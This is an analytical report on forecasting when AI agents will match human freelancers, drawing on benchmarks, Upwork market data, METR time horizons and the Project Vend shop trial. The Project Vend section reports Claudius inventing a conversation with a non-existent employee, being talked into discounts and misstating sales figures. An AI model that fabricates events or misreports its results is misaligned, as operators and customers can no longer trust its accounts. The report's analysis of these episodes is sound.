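The small economic effects that Ho noted are weak evidence against GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues had already argued that electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread because companies had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. A test of ability is useful because it can give results before those changes happen. Ho was writing four months after GDPval came out, when few companies would have had time to reorganise around the newest models.

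Slow adoption can't explain the failures in Epoch's trials, though, because its staff gave the work directly to the models. The trials are good evidence that a model can match professionals on GDPval and still fall short in an actual job. They cover only a few tasks at one research organisation, which also set the standard, so they can't show how large the gap is elsewhere.

Both of Epoch's criticisms are weaker for freelance work. Brand and Burnham accepted that self-contained briefs are more realistic for freelance projects, which need less background than office work. Ho's point about employees moving on to other tasks also applies less, because once an agent completes a commissioned floor plan to the client's satisfaction, the freelancer has no work left on that commission.

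Freelancers have to ask questions and revise their work, and most of these benchmarks leave out those steps. But adding them could raise an agent's score as well as lower it. In UpBench, one round of comments increased the number of completed jobs by 29% to 71%, depending on the model. High scores on a representative set of freelance projects would therefore be fairly direct evidence about task markets, but much weaker evidence about salaried jobs.

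### How much work the benchmarks cover

Existing benchmarks leave out most of the work people do. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with O*NET, a US government database that divides 923 occupations into 18,797 tasks. An AI model matched each benchmark question to the O*NET tasks it resembled, and a task counted as covered if at least five questions matched it. Only 924 tasks, or about 5%, were covered. They belonged to 208 occupations, but an occupation counted even if only one of its tasks was covered.

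Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all. It sells expert-made data and tests to AI developers, so it benefits if they conclude that they need more benchmarks. Mercor calls the results provisional and acknowledges that an incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is. It also left out benchmarks that leading models had already mastered and those with fewer than 25 public tasks. The second rule would exclude the Remote Labor Index, which has ten.

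The 90% figure includes nursing, building and other work that nobody could do remotely. In computing and mathematics, 29 of 36 occupations have at least one covered task, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. But coverage of office work has large gaps too. The benchmarks test many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks.

Coverage also depends on how finely one divides the work. The public part of GDPval includes 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities, or 63%, but only 14% of the 1,470 narrower tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues compared it with. Almost any research task would cover the broad activity "getting information", but success at one such task is weak evidence of success at the others.

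In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against aiming for broad coverage, because AI's effects will be concentrated in a few fields and many tasks already aren't valuable enough to justify paying for Fable 5.2. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, finance and law, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This is a sensible way to find out where the most expensive models are worth buying, but it is less useful for predicting when AI will match freelancers. Half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less, and an agent would have to do these cheap, ordinary projects too.

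## Evidence from live markets

Benchmarks leave out haggling customers, unreliable suppliers and rivals who charge less. Researchers have tested how AI agents cope with these by putting them in charge of small businesses and tracking whether the businesses made money. Economists have instead studied what happened to human freelancers once their clients could use AI.

### An AI agent runs an office shop

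The best-documented attempt at something like Suleyman's $1 million test was much smaller. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, reordered goods and dealt with customers over the office messaging service. According to the instructions that the software developer Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

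Andon Labs staff did the physical work, such as restocking the shop. They also acted as its wholesaler, though the agent wasn't told this. The customers were real, but nearly all were Anthropic employees, and many enjoyed trying to trick the agent.

Claudius lost money. Its worst losses came after an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without checking its costs. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

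Employees easily talked Claudius into discounts. One questioned whether a 25% staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never established what triggered this. Its staff were baffled but kept using the shop.

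### The shop stops losing money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now browse the web, look up customer records, see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a person before buying anything. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

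A second agent, which served as the shop's chief executive, reported sales of $2,649.20 so far that quarter, against a target of $15,000. It also misstated the remaining gap by about $64.

Anthropic credits much of the improvement to making Claudius follow procedures. Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, so customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. The AI chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

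The customers had also grown tired of pressing for deals, which made the shop easier to run. Because the model, tools, instructions and customers' behaviour all changed, the results can't show how much of the improvement came from a better model.

Claudius could still get into serious trouble. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic later lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters found ways to get goods for free.

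People still delivered goods, stacked shelves and helped the agents resolve disputes with customers. A full account of the profits would have to subtract the cost of that help and of the time engineers spent improving the instructions and tools.

Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that kept the shop mostly profitable, completed only five of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index. But Project Vend tested some skills that the benchmarks leave out, such as setting prices and refusing unreasonable requests. A freelance agent that gave every client a discount and unlimited revisions could lose money even if its work was excellent.

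Andon Labs also created Vending-Bench, in which models run a vending business with simulated customers, suppliers and money, so its profits aren't real earnings. The simulation lets researchers compare models under the same conditions, but its designers would have to think of the onion contract before they could test for it.

### Newer models and real freelance jobs

The models in Project Vend are now more than a year old. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business as one of several demanding tests. Mowshowitz reports that Mollick afterward called the model "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence), but gives no sales, costs or profit for the business. Anthropic had released the model only a week before Mowshowitz wrote, which is too short a time to show whether a new business can keep its customers, so forecasters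 can't yet learn much from the trial about the model's earning ability.

There seems to be no published trial in which an agent openly competed for jobs on a public task market, delivered the work and reported its earnings after costs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet "earned" $403,000 on the SWE-Lancer benchmark, but no client paid it that money. Agents may already be earning real money through people's accounts, but nobody has published the results.

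### Comparing freelancers before and after ChatGPT

There is much more data on human freelancers. Task markets are also a good place to look for early effects of AI, because clients can change how they handle a short job much faster than they can replace an employee. Xiang Hui and Oren Reshef chose to study Upwork for this reason, according to WashU Olin's *Study* (2023).

A simple comparison of freelancers' work before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could be misleading. Demand might have fallen anyway, for example because interest rates rose. Economists therefore compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks ("exposed" occupations) with those in which it can do few. They measure the change in each group and subtract one from the other, which gives the method its name, difference-in-differences:

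effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Suppose translators had 10,000 contracts in the year before ChatGPT and 7,200 in a later year, while photographers went from 10,000 to 8,000. If translators' contracts would have fallen at the same rate as photographers' without AI, translators would also have had 8,000. They had 800 fewer, so the estimated effect of AI is a 10% fall from that level, although their contracts fell by 28% in total.

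That estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Economists can check whether the groups did so before ChatGPT, but not whether they would have continued to. If start-ups ran short of money in 2023 and cut their spending on web copy but not on photography, economists using this method would wrongly attribute the difference to AI.

The method can also understate the effect. Translators who lose work may start competing for jobs in less exposed occupations, which leaves fewer contracts for the people already there and narrows the gap between the groups. If AI reduced demand equally in every occupation, the estimated effect would be zero.

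In an early study, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu examined 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023. Posts for easily automated work fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

### What happened to established freelancers on Upwork

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts over a much longer period, from January 2021 to March 2026. They gave each freelancer an exposure score, the share of tasks in their occupation that a language model could speed up by at least half without lowering the quality. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80, the highest in the sample. The score counts what a language model can do without additional software, so it describes a chatbot better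 than an AI agent.

After ChatGPT's release, demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7.0% relative to a category with no exposure. The gap widened to 9.6% in the year to March 2026.

Those percentages compare the two ends of the exposure scale. The average freelancer's exposure was 0.252, about a third of the maximum. Siddiq and Zhang assume that the effect rises linearly with exposure, so their model implies a fall of only about 2% for a freelancer with average exposure.

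The 7.0% is also only an approximate fall in contracts. Freelancers had no contracts in more than half of the quarterly records, and zero has no logarithm, so Siddiq and Zhang added one to each count before taking logarithms. For someone with two contracts a quarter, close to the average, a 7% fall in the adjusted count takes it from 3 to 2.79, so the actual count falls from 2 to 1.79, or by about 10%.

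Clients also began to choose freelancers differently. Siddiq and Zhang built a model that used each freelancer's price and the rest of their profile to predict how many contracts they would win, then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed categories, freelancers' self-descriptions, credentials and reputation together became 7.8% less important, while price became 1.1% more important.

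Work also moved towards cheaper freelancers. In the final year, the gap in demand between the more expensive and cheaper halves of freelancers shrank by 7.9% more in the most exposed categories than in unexposed ones. The estimate for the whole period after ChatGPT's release was 3.2%, which could be due to chance. Hui, Reshef and Luofeng Zhou had already found the steepest losses among high earners, according to INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*.

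Siddiq and Zhang suggest that clients expect AI to make freelancers' work more alike, and so see less reason to pay for experience. If so, a cheap freelancer with AI has become a closer substitute for an expensive one. This substantial change in the market could happen even while AI was still unable to complete most projects without a person.

The choice of freelancers may also have affected the results. Siddiq and Zhang included only people who started a contract in 2022 and whose profiles were still visible in March 2026. The freelancers who lost the most work may have closed their accounts, in which case the true fall was larger. But the study leaves out people who joined after 2022. If newcomers using AI won translation contracts from established translators, the study would record a fall in demand even if clients were buying as much translation from people as before.

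Before ChatGPT, the importance of descriptions, credentials and reputation was not changing differently in exposed and unexposed categories, which supports most of the findings on how clients choose. The importance of price was already changing differently, but those earlier movements were only about a seventh as large as the later effect.

Demirci and colleagues found a 21% fall and Siddiq and Zhang found a 7.0% fall, but they measured different things. Demirci and colleagues counted job posts in the first eight months after ChatGPT's release and compared them with posts for manual-intensive work. Siddiq and Zhang counted contracts won by established freelancers over more than three years.

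### Small contracts have suffered most

Upwork has blamed AI for a loss of small jobs. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported Upwork data suggesting that AI was replacing simple, repetitive work. In a transcript published by Intrinsic Alpha (2026), Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, told investors that faster adoption of AI had reduced client activity on contracts of $500 or less since late February 2026, and that automation was speeding up. According to Barchart, Upwork's managers said that clients were using AI tools to do simple tasks themselves.

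Most of the Remote Labor Index falls within that price range, since half of its projects cost $200 or less. But the tasks clients now do themselves may be much simpler than the index's projects, which include floor plans and 3D models. When a client stops paying $50 for a product description, that adds to the fall in small contracts, but it doesn't show that AI can draw a floor plan.

MarketBeat's *Upwork Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) links the weakness in small contracts to AI, but also to inflation, tariffs, energy costs and interest rates, which are especially hard on very small businesses. Brown blamed fears about war for a separate slowdown in larger contracts. Upwork called AI's overall effect "marginally a net headwind", as Barchart reports, but expected AI to help the company in the long run.

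Index.vn reports Upwork's estimate that work at risk from AI made up about 10% of spending on the platform, down from 11% a year earlier. The share may have fallen because clients were spending more on other work, which could be good news for freelancers, or because the vulnerable jobs had already gone, which is the problem of a shifting sample again. If total spending had stayed the same, spending on at-risk work would have fallen by about 9%, though rounding makes that figure very rough.

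Total spending on Upwork fell by 4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to $966.4 million, according to AllMind's *Upwork (UPWK) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Spending per client rose by 5% to a record $5,230, and Quartr's *Upwork (UPWK) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that this was its eighth quarter of growth in a row. Average spending per client can rise when clients with only small jobs leave, even if the remaining clients spend no more than before.

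Counts of job posts show a similar pattern. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese news article, cites figures from Vollna, a company that tracks freelance job posts. Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork posts from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories. Posts for entry-level work then fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

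Posts didn't always fall more in categories more exposed to AI. In 2025, they fell by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation, the most exposed category in Siddiq and Zhang's data. Something besides language models' ability to do the tasks must have contributed, such as weak demand for technology projects or clients moving elsewhere.

A fall on one platform doesn't necessarily mean less freelance work overall, either. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled US knowledge workers and found that the share who freelance had risen from 28% to 38% in a year. But Fiverr, a competing task market, shows a similar split between small and large jobs. Huxiu reports that Fiverr's active buyers fell by 21.9% in a year, while the number of clients who completed projects worth more than $1,000 grew by 13%.

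### New work that involves AI

Some of the money that clients save on simple tasks may go to new kinds of work. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study of how AI is changing freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reports that demand is shifting between services and that clients are asking for AI in more kinds of work, often in new combinations of tasks. AI-related projects also have larger budgets and take more hours.

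Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) measures those differences with data up to April 2026. AI-related fixed-price posts had budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same subcategory and month, while posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts logged about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

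Most of the extra money therefore seems to pay for extra work. A contract with 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate would cost about 43% more, which would account for most of the 52% difference in budgets. The comparison is rough because the budgets and hours come from different sets of contracts. The study also can't show that adding AI to a project makes it larger, since clients with large projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

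Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* advertises a much bigger pay advantage, with freelancers doing AI-related work earning over 40% more per hour on average. That figure compares them with everyone else on the platform, including people in badly paid occupations, whereas the joint study compares similar kinds of work. The two measures also cover different periods, and one uses earnings while the other uses posted rates. Still, the contrast suggests that AI-related work pays well largely because much of it is in fields such as software that already paid well.

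According to Index.vn, Upwork said AI-related work made up 8% of marketplace spending in early 2026 and was growing by more than 40% a year. Huxiu reports that in generative AI and creative production, one of the busiest areas, new contracts rose by 90% in a year while average income per contract fell by 13%. Spending in that area would still have grown by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 = 1.653).

Some of this new work exists because AI makes mistakes. Huxiu, citing Upwork's research, reports that jobs repairing or finishing AI output grew by 70% in a year. For example, a client might generate the pictures for a children's book with AI, then pay an illustrator to make the characters look the same on every page. These jobs are evidence that AI output still falls short of what clients want, and that clients find it useful as a starting point.

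### Why markets and benchmarks can disagree

Demand for freelancers exposed to AI was falling well before agents could do many freelance projects. In October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but established freelancers in the most exposed categories had already lost work. Chatbots had affected writing and translation, while the index deliberately left out content writing and included many visual projects that AI still did badly.

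The latest agents may have the opposite pattern, with high scores but little visible effect on the market so far. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, and the price data in the OpenAI and Upwork study end in April. At that time, the highest known score on the index was 4.17%. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, so neither study can show how clients have responded to agents that score this high.

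Clients often use AI in ways that job posts can't capture. In *Work at the Frontier*, an earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 43.5% of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific work concerned tasks that had historically belonged to another occupation. For example, an engineer might use ChatGPT to write an advertisement. But many of those users would never have hired a freelancer, so the figure doesn't measure lost freelance work.

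In Fiverr surveys cited by Huxiu, the share of the platform's freelancers who used AI tools rose from 63% in 2024 to 76% in 2025. Brown said in PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* that clients increasingly take AI use for granted and don't mention it in the job description. Counting job posts that mention AI will therefore miss a growing share of the work that involves it.

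Suppose clients used to post 1,000 translation jobs a month and now post 600. They do 250 of the missing jobs themselves with AI and have dropped the other 150 to save money. Clients have replaced freelancers with AI on 25% of the original jobs, but posts have fallen by 40%. Now suppose freelancers also let AI do nearly all the translating on half of the remaining 600 jobs. AI would then be doing most of the work on 55% of the original jobs, but there would still be 600 posts.

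Even detailed records of a single freelancer can be hard to interpret. Marcus Grimm, a marketing specialist whom Upwork has used as an example, used AI to go from about four clients to eight and cut the time each one needed from ten hours a week to five. Grimm still works 40 hours a week. A researcher could conclude that demand for Grimm's work had risen or fallen, depending on whether they counted contracts or hours per contract.

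### Who owns the data

Upwork holds the most useful records, including job posts, proposals, payments and disputes. It earns money when people hire freelancers and wants investors to believe that AI will help its business, so its statements about losing small contracts are more credible. However, blaming AI also lets managers explain weak results without faulting their own decisions.

OpenAI has an interest in the findings too. It sells models that clients might use in place of freelancers, so it would presumably prefer evidence that AI creates work. Upwork is also a customer that uses OpenAI's models to detect fraudulent job posts, according to OpenAI. The companies agreed in December 2025 to offer AI training to freelancers, and ChatGPT users can now search for freelancers through an Upwork app (Yeung, 2026, *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers*). The joint study could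 still be right despite these ties, but outside researchers would need the underlying records to check its choices, such as which posts count as "AI-related".

Independent researchers can usually collect data only from public pages. Siddiq and Zhang could see profiles and completed contracts but not job posts or losing proposals. They had only the hourly rates that freelancers displayed in March 2026, so they couldn't track how each person's rate changed. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) covers more than 1.8 million job posts and 3.8 million users from Freelancer.com, another large task market. Data from several platforms make it easier to tell a general change from one company's troubles, but public pages don't show whether a client was satisfied with work done privately by AI.

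### What would count as AI matching freelancers

AI agents would be matching people in the market if they won contracts from strangers, and clients accepted their work, rated it and hired them again about as often as they did human freelancers on similar jobs. The clearest evidence of this would come from accounts that openly belong to AI agents. The operators would have to disclose any human help, and the results would have to cover contracts well above $500 as well as small ones. A fall in job posts or freelancers' pay would not be enough, because both can happen when budgets shrink or when more people compete for the same work.

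Much of AI's work would still happen outside the platform, so researchers could survey clients who had stopped posting a certain kind of job. They could ask whether these clients now do the job with AI, whether they use the result unedited, and how long they spend on it. A client who spends three hours correcting an AI-made video has replaced the freelancer partly with their own labour, and one who later hires someone to repair the video hasn't replaced the freelancer at all.

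Upwork could produce better evidence than either of these by showing AI agents alongside freelancers in the search results of randomly chosen clients. It could then compare how many jobs ended in accepted work, a dispute or a repeat order for those clients and for the rest. Random assignment would remove the need to assume that translators and photographers would otherwise have followed the same trend. If clients who could hire an agent chose one for half of their projects and were as satisfied as clients who couldn't, AI would have matched freelancers on those projects, regardless of interest rates at the time.

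## Extrapolating from trends

Benchmarks and market records show what AI has done so far. To get a date from them, a forecaster has to assume that some measure will keep changing at its recent rate, then calculate when it will reach a chosen level. The best-known series tracks the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. It goes back to models from 2019 but covers mostly one kind of work. The Remote Labor Index covers much more of what freelancers do, but its scores only go back to October 2025.

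### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model can work unattended. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

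METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Contractors with about five years' relevant experience attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages their successful times, or uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable ones. The AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results:

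*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half), and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again after a failure would often have been useless.

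### From a horizon to a date

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

If the horizon is now *H* and doubles every *D* months, it will reach a target *T* in

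*D* × log₂(*T* / *H*) months.

A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach that length in early September 2027. At seven months per doubling, METR's original estimate of the long-run rate, they would reach it around June 2028. METR's first extrapolation gave 2030, as it says in a note on the limits of its method (METR, 2026).

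The 27-hour starting point is less certain than it looks. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also tested how its own choices affected the estimate. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes cut it to 9 hours. This second change lowered the estimate despite improving the results, because the model's actual failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and so extended it further into the long tasks.

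Errors like these affect the forecast date less than one might expect. If the true horizon is half the published one, the date moves back by 3.6 months, which is one doubling time. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

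A bigger concern for forecasters is whether the doubling time stays constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking them two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth may have come from this easier range, which the best models are now well past.

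Small changes in doubling time add up over many doublings. A target of three working years, or about 6,000 hours, is 7.8 doublings away. At a steady 3.6 months each, those doublings take 28 months. If each one takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 20 months, and if each takes 10% more, 40. METR reports that in a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a setting of this kind can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data on how to choose that setting.

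### From software to remote work

Applying these dates to remote work means assuming that other skills improve as fast as software skills, and that any gap between them is known. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

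If that ratio still held, a 27-hour software horizon would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes of visual computer work. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, computer use would trail software by 19 to 24 months. The gap is probably smaller now, because agents have become much better at operating graphical programs since METR measured it. But Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

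Most freelance work has no such check. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new tests for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

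*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with data from AI companies on the work their own staff give to models. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

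The size of that gap is uncertain because Naam converted scores on a general capability index into horizons instead of using direct measurements. Employees may also give models some impossible tasks, and harder tasks as the models improve, which would lower the measured growth. Even so, a forecaster who moves from benchmark tasks to real work should allow for a much lower starting point and possibly a slower trend.

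A common objection to METR's task times is that its contractors had never seen the projects before, so they took longer than someone familiar with the work would have. METR therefore compares the times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor. They are too long to represent salaried jobs but about right for a task market.

### Why time horizons don't fit the index

Time horizons work only if longer tasks are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety grouped Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken the freelancer and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

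This leaves no usable time horizon to extrapolate. If an agent completes 15.8% of projects at every length, its success curve never crosses 50%, so it has no 50% horizon. If its success rate rises with length, the curve might cross 50%, but the agent would then do better on projects longer than its horizon.

Opus 4.6 completed ten of the index's 240 projects, far below a forecast based on its software horizon. That horizon was about 12 hours, almost the same as the index's median project time of 11.5 hours, so anyone who applied it directly would have expected the model to complete about half of the projects.

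Sampling error is unlikely to be hiding a strong effect of length. If success fell as steeply as in the earlier example (*β* = 0.6), an agent that completed 30% of three-hour projects would complete about 7% of fifty-hour ones. With 60 projects in each group, a difference that large would usually be obvious. Length could still matter within a single field, because the index mixes fields that are easy for AI with hard ones. But there is evidence against this even in software. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly follow its hours, and a model's success.

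The Center for AI Safety accepts that time horizons work in fields such as coding, and that the pattern may change as models improve. For now, METR's trend is good evidence that AI is improving quickly at software, but it can't show when AI will match people at freelance work in general.

### Fitting the index itself

The alternative is to extrapolate the index's own scores. A straight line through the percentages would soon pass 100%, so forecasters often use log-odds instead. The odds are the share of projects the agent completed divided by the share it didn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

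log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has log-odds of ln(4), or 1.39. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages, which rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

| Results published | Best score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 0.026 | −3.66 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 0.188 | −1.67 |
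| November 2026 | 41.3% | 0.704 | −0.35 |

About 12.3 months passed between the launch of the index at the end of October 2025 and the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The slope of a line from the first score to the last is

(−0.35 + 3.66) / 12.3 ≈ 0.27 a month,

which means that the odds grow by about 31% every month. To reach 50%, the log-odds have to rise by another 0.35, which takes 1.3 months and gives a date around the end of 2026. To reach 80%, they have to rise by 1.74, which takes 6.4 months and gives a date in late May 2027.

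The line predicts about 19% for July, but the middle score, from Fable 5, was 15.8%. Scores rose more slowly than the line before July and faster afterwards.

### How far the dates can move

Two points determine this line, and the later one comes from a single model, Fable 5.2. The next-best score in Anthropic's November table was 21.3%, for Opus 5.5. If Anthropic had not released Fable 5.2, the same method would have predicted a score of 80% in January 2028. The table in this section shows how this and some other reasonable changes affect the forecast.

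| Assumption | 50% reached | 80% reached |
|---|---|---|
| Line from the launch score to Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | Late May 2027 |
| Only the rate since July 2026 | December 2026 | Mid-April 2027 |
| Fable 5.2 left out, Opus 5.5 as the latest point | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| Launch score of 5% with a better set-up | December 2026 | Mid-July 2027 |
| No agent can score above 85% | December 2026 | Mid-September 2027 |

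The launch score of 5% is a guess at what the best early agent might have scored with the better set-up that agents had by July 2026. Any gain from that set-up was a one-off, because installing the same programs again wouldn't raise scores further, though better scaffolds may still do so.

Sampling error matters most in the launch score. Manus completed only six of the 240 projects. If those projects were a random sample of similar work, its true success rate could have been between about 1.1% and 5.5%. That alone could move the 80% date from mid-April to late July 2027. The uncertainty of about six percentage points in Fable 5.2's score has a smaller effect, because a change of a few points alters the odds much less near 50% than near zero.

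The 85% limit in the last row is also invented. Even an excellent agent would probably lose some comparisons with the original freelancers, but nobody knows how many. A forecaster can allow for a limit *c* by replacing 1 − *p* with *c* − *p* in the formula. The 50% date hardly moves, but the 80% date comes almost four months later because 80% is close to the limit. With a limit of 75%, an agent would never score 80%.

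The remaining projects may also be harder in a way the line doesn't capture. Extending the line means assuming that an agent's chances on all kinds of project will keep improving together. Suppose a quarter of the projects need a skill that agents still lack. Scores could then follow the line past 50% and stall at 75% until a developer built an agent with that skill.

Progress could also speed up. Newsroom America mentions a METR study, published in November with many redactions, that suggests AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Developers who publish their scores on the index also have a reason to train models on projects like those in the index. That could raise scores quickly without improving models equally at the kinds of freelance work that the index leaves out.

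The 50% forecast is much better supported than the 80% one. To reach 50%, an agent must complete 21 more projects than Fable 5.2 did, and every version in the table reaches that level by June 2027. To reach 80%, it must complete 93 more. Late May 2027 is a reasonable central estimate if the trend holds, but the evidence is too thin to rule out 2028 or later. Neither date applies to salaried work, since Fable 5.2 also did not meet the standard for employees in Hong's trial at Epoch AI.

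### From scores to lost wages

Forecasting the score is also very different from forecasting anyone's income. The Center for AI Safety linked the two in July 2026, when it launched a website that estimates how much AI-related job losses cost each US state per person. *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) lists the inputs as job cuts that employers attribute to AI, the average salary of those workers and "potential wages lost", but gives no formula for combining them.

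The simplest calculation would multiply the number of job cuts linked to AI by the average salary and divide by the population. The *Challenger Report* (2026), from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts 101,743 announced US job cuts that employers linked to AI in the first half of 2026, about 23% of all cuts. The Center for AI Safety uses $90,000 as an example of a software engineer's salary. If every worker earned that much, their salaries would total $9.2 billion a year, or about $27 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

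That figure assumes everyone who lost a job stayed out of work for a year. If they found equally well-paid jobs after four months on average, the loss would be $9 per person. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that its dashboard leaves out re-employment, productivity gains and the jobs AI creates.

The job-cut figures also have problems. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, cautions that announced cuts can include vacancies and that some cuts never happen. In either case, no current employee loses wages. Employers also choose whether to attribute cuts to AI, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) describes a shift from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively. The firm found few AI-related cuts outside technology. Some employers may replace people with AI but give a different reason, which would make the count too low.

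The dashboard doesn't count freelancers, whose work the Remote Labor Index measures, because a client who stops commissioning videos doesn't announce a layoff.

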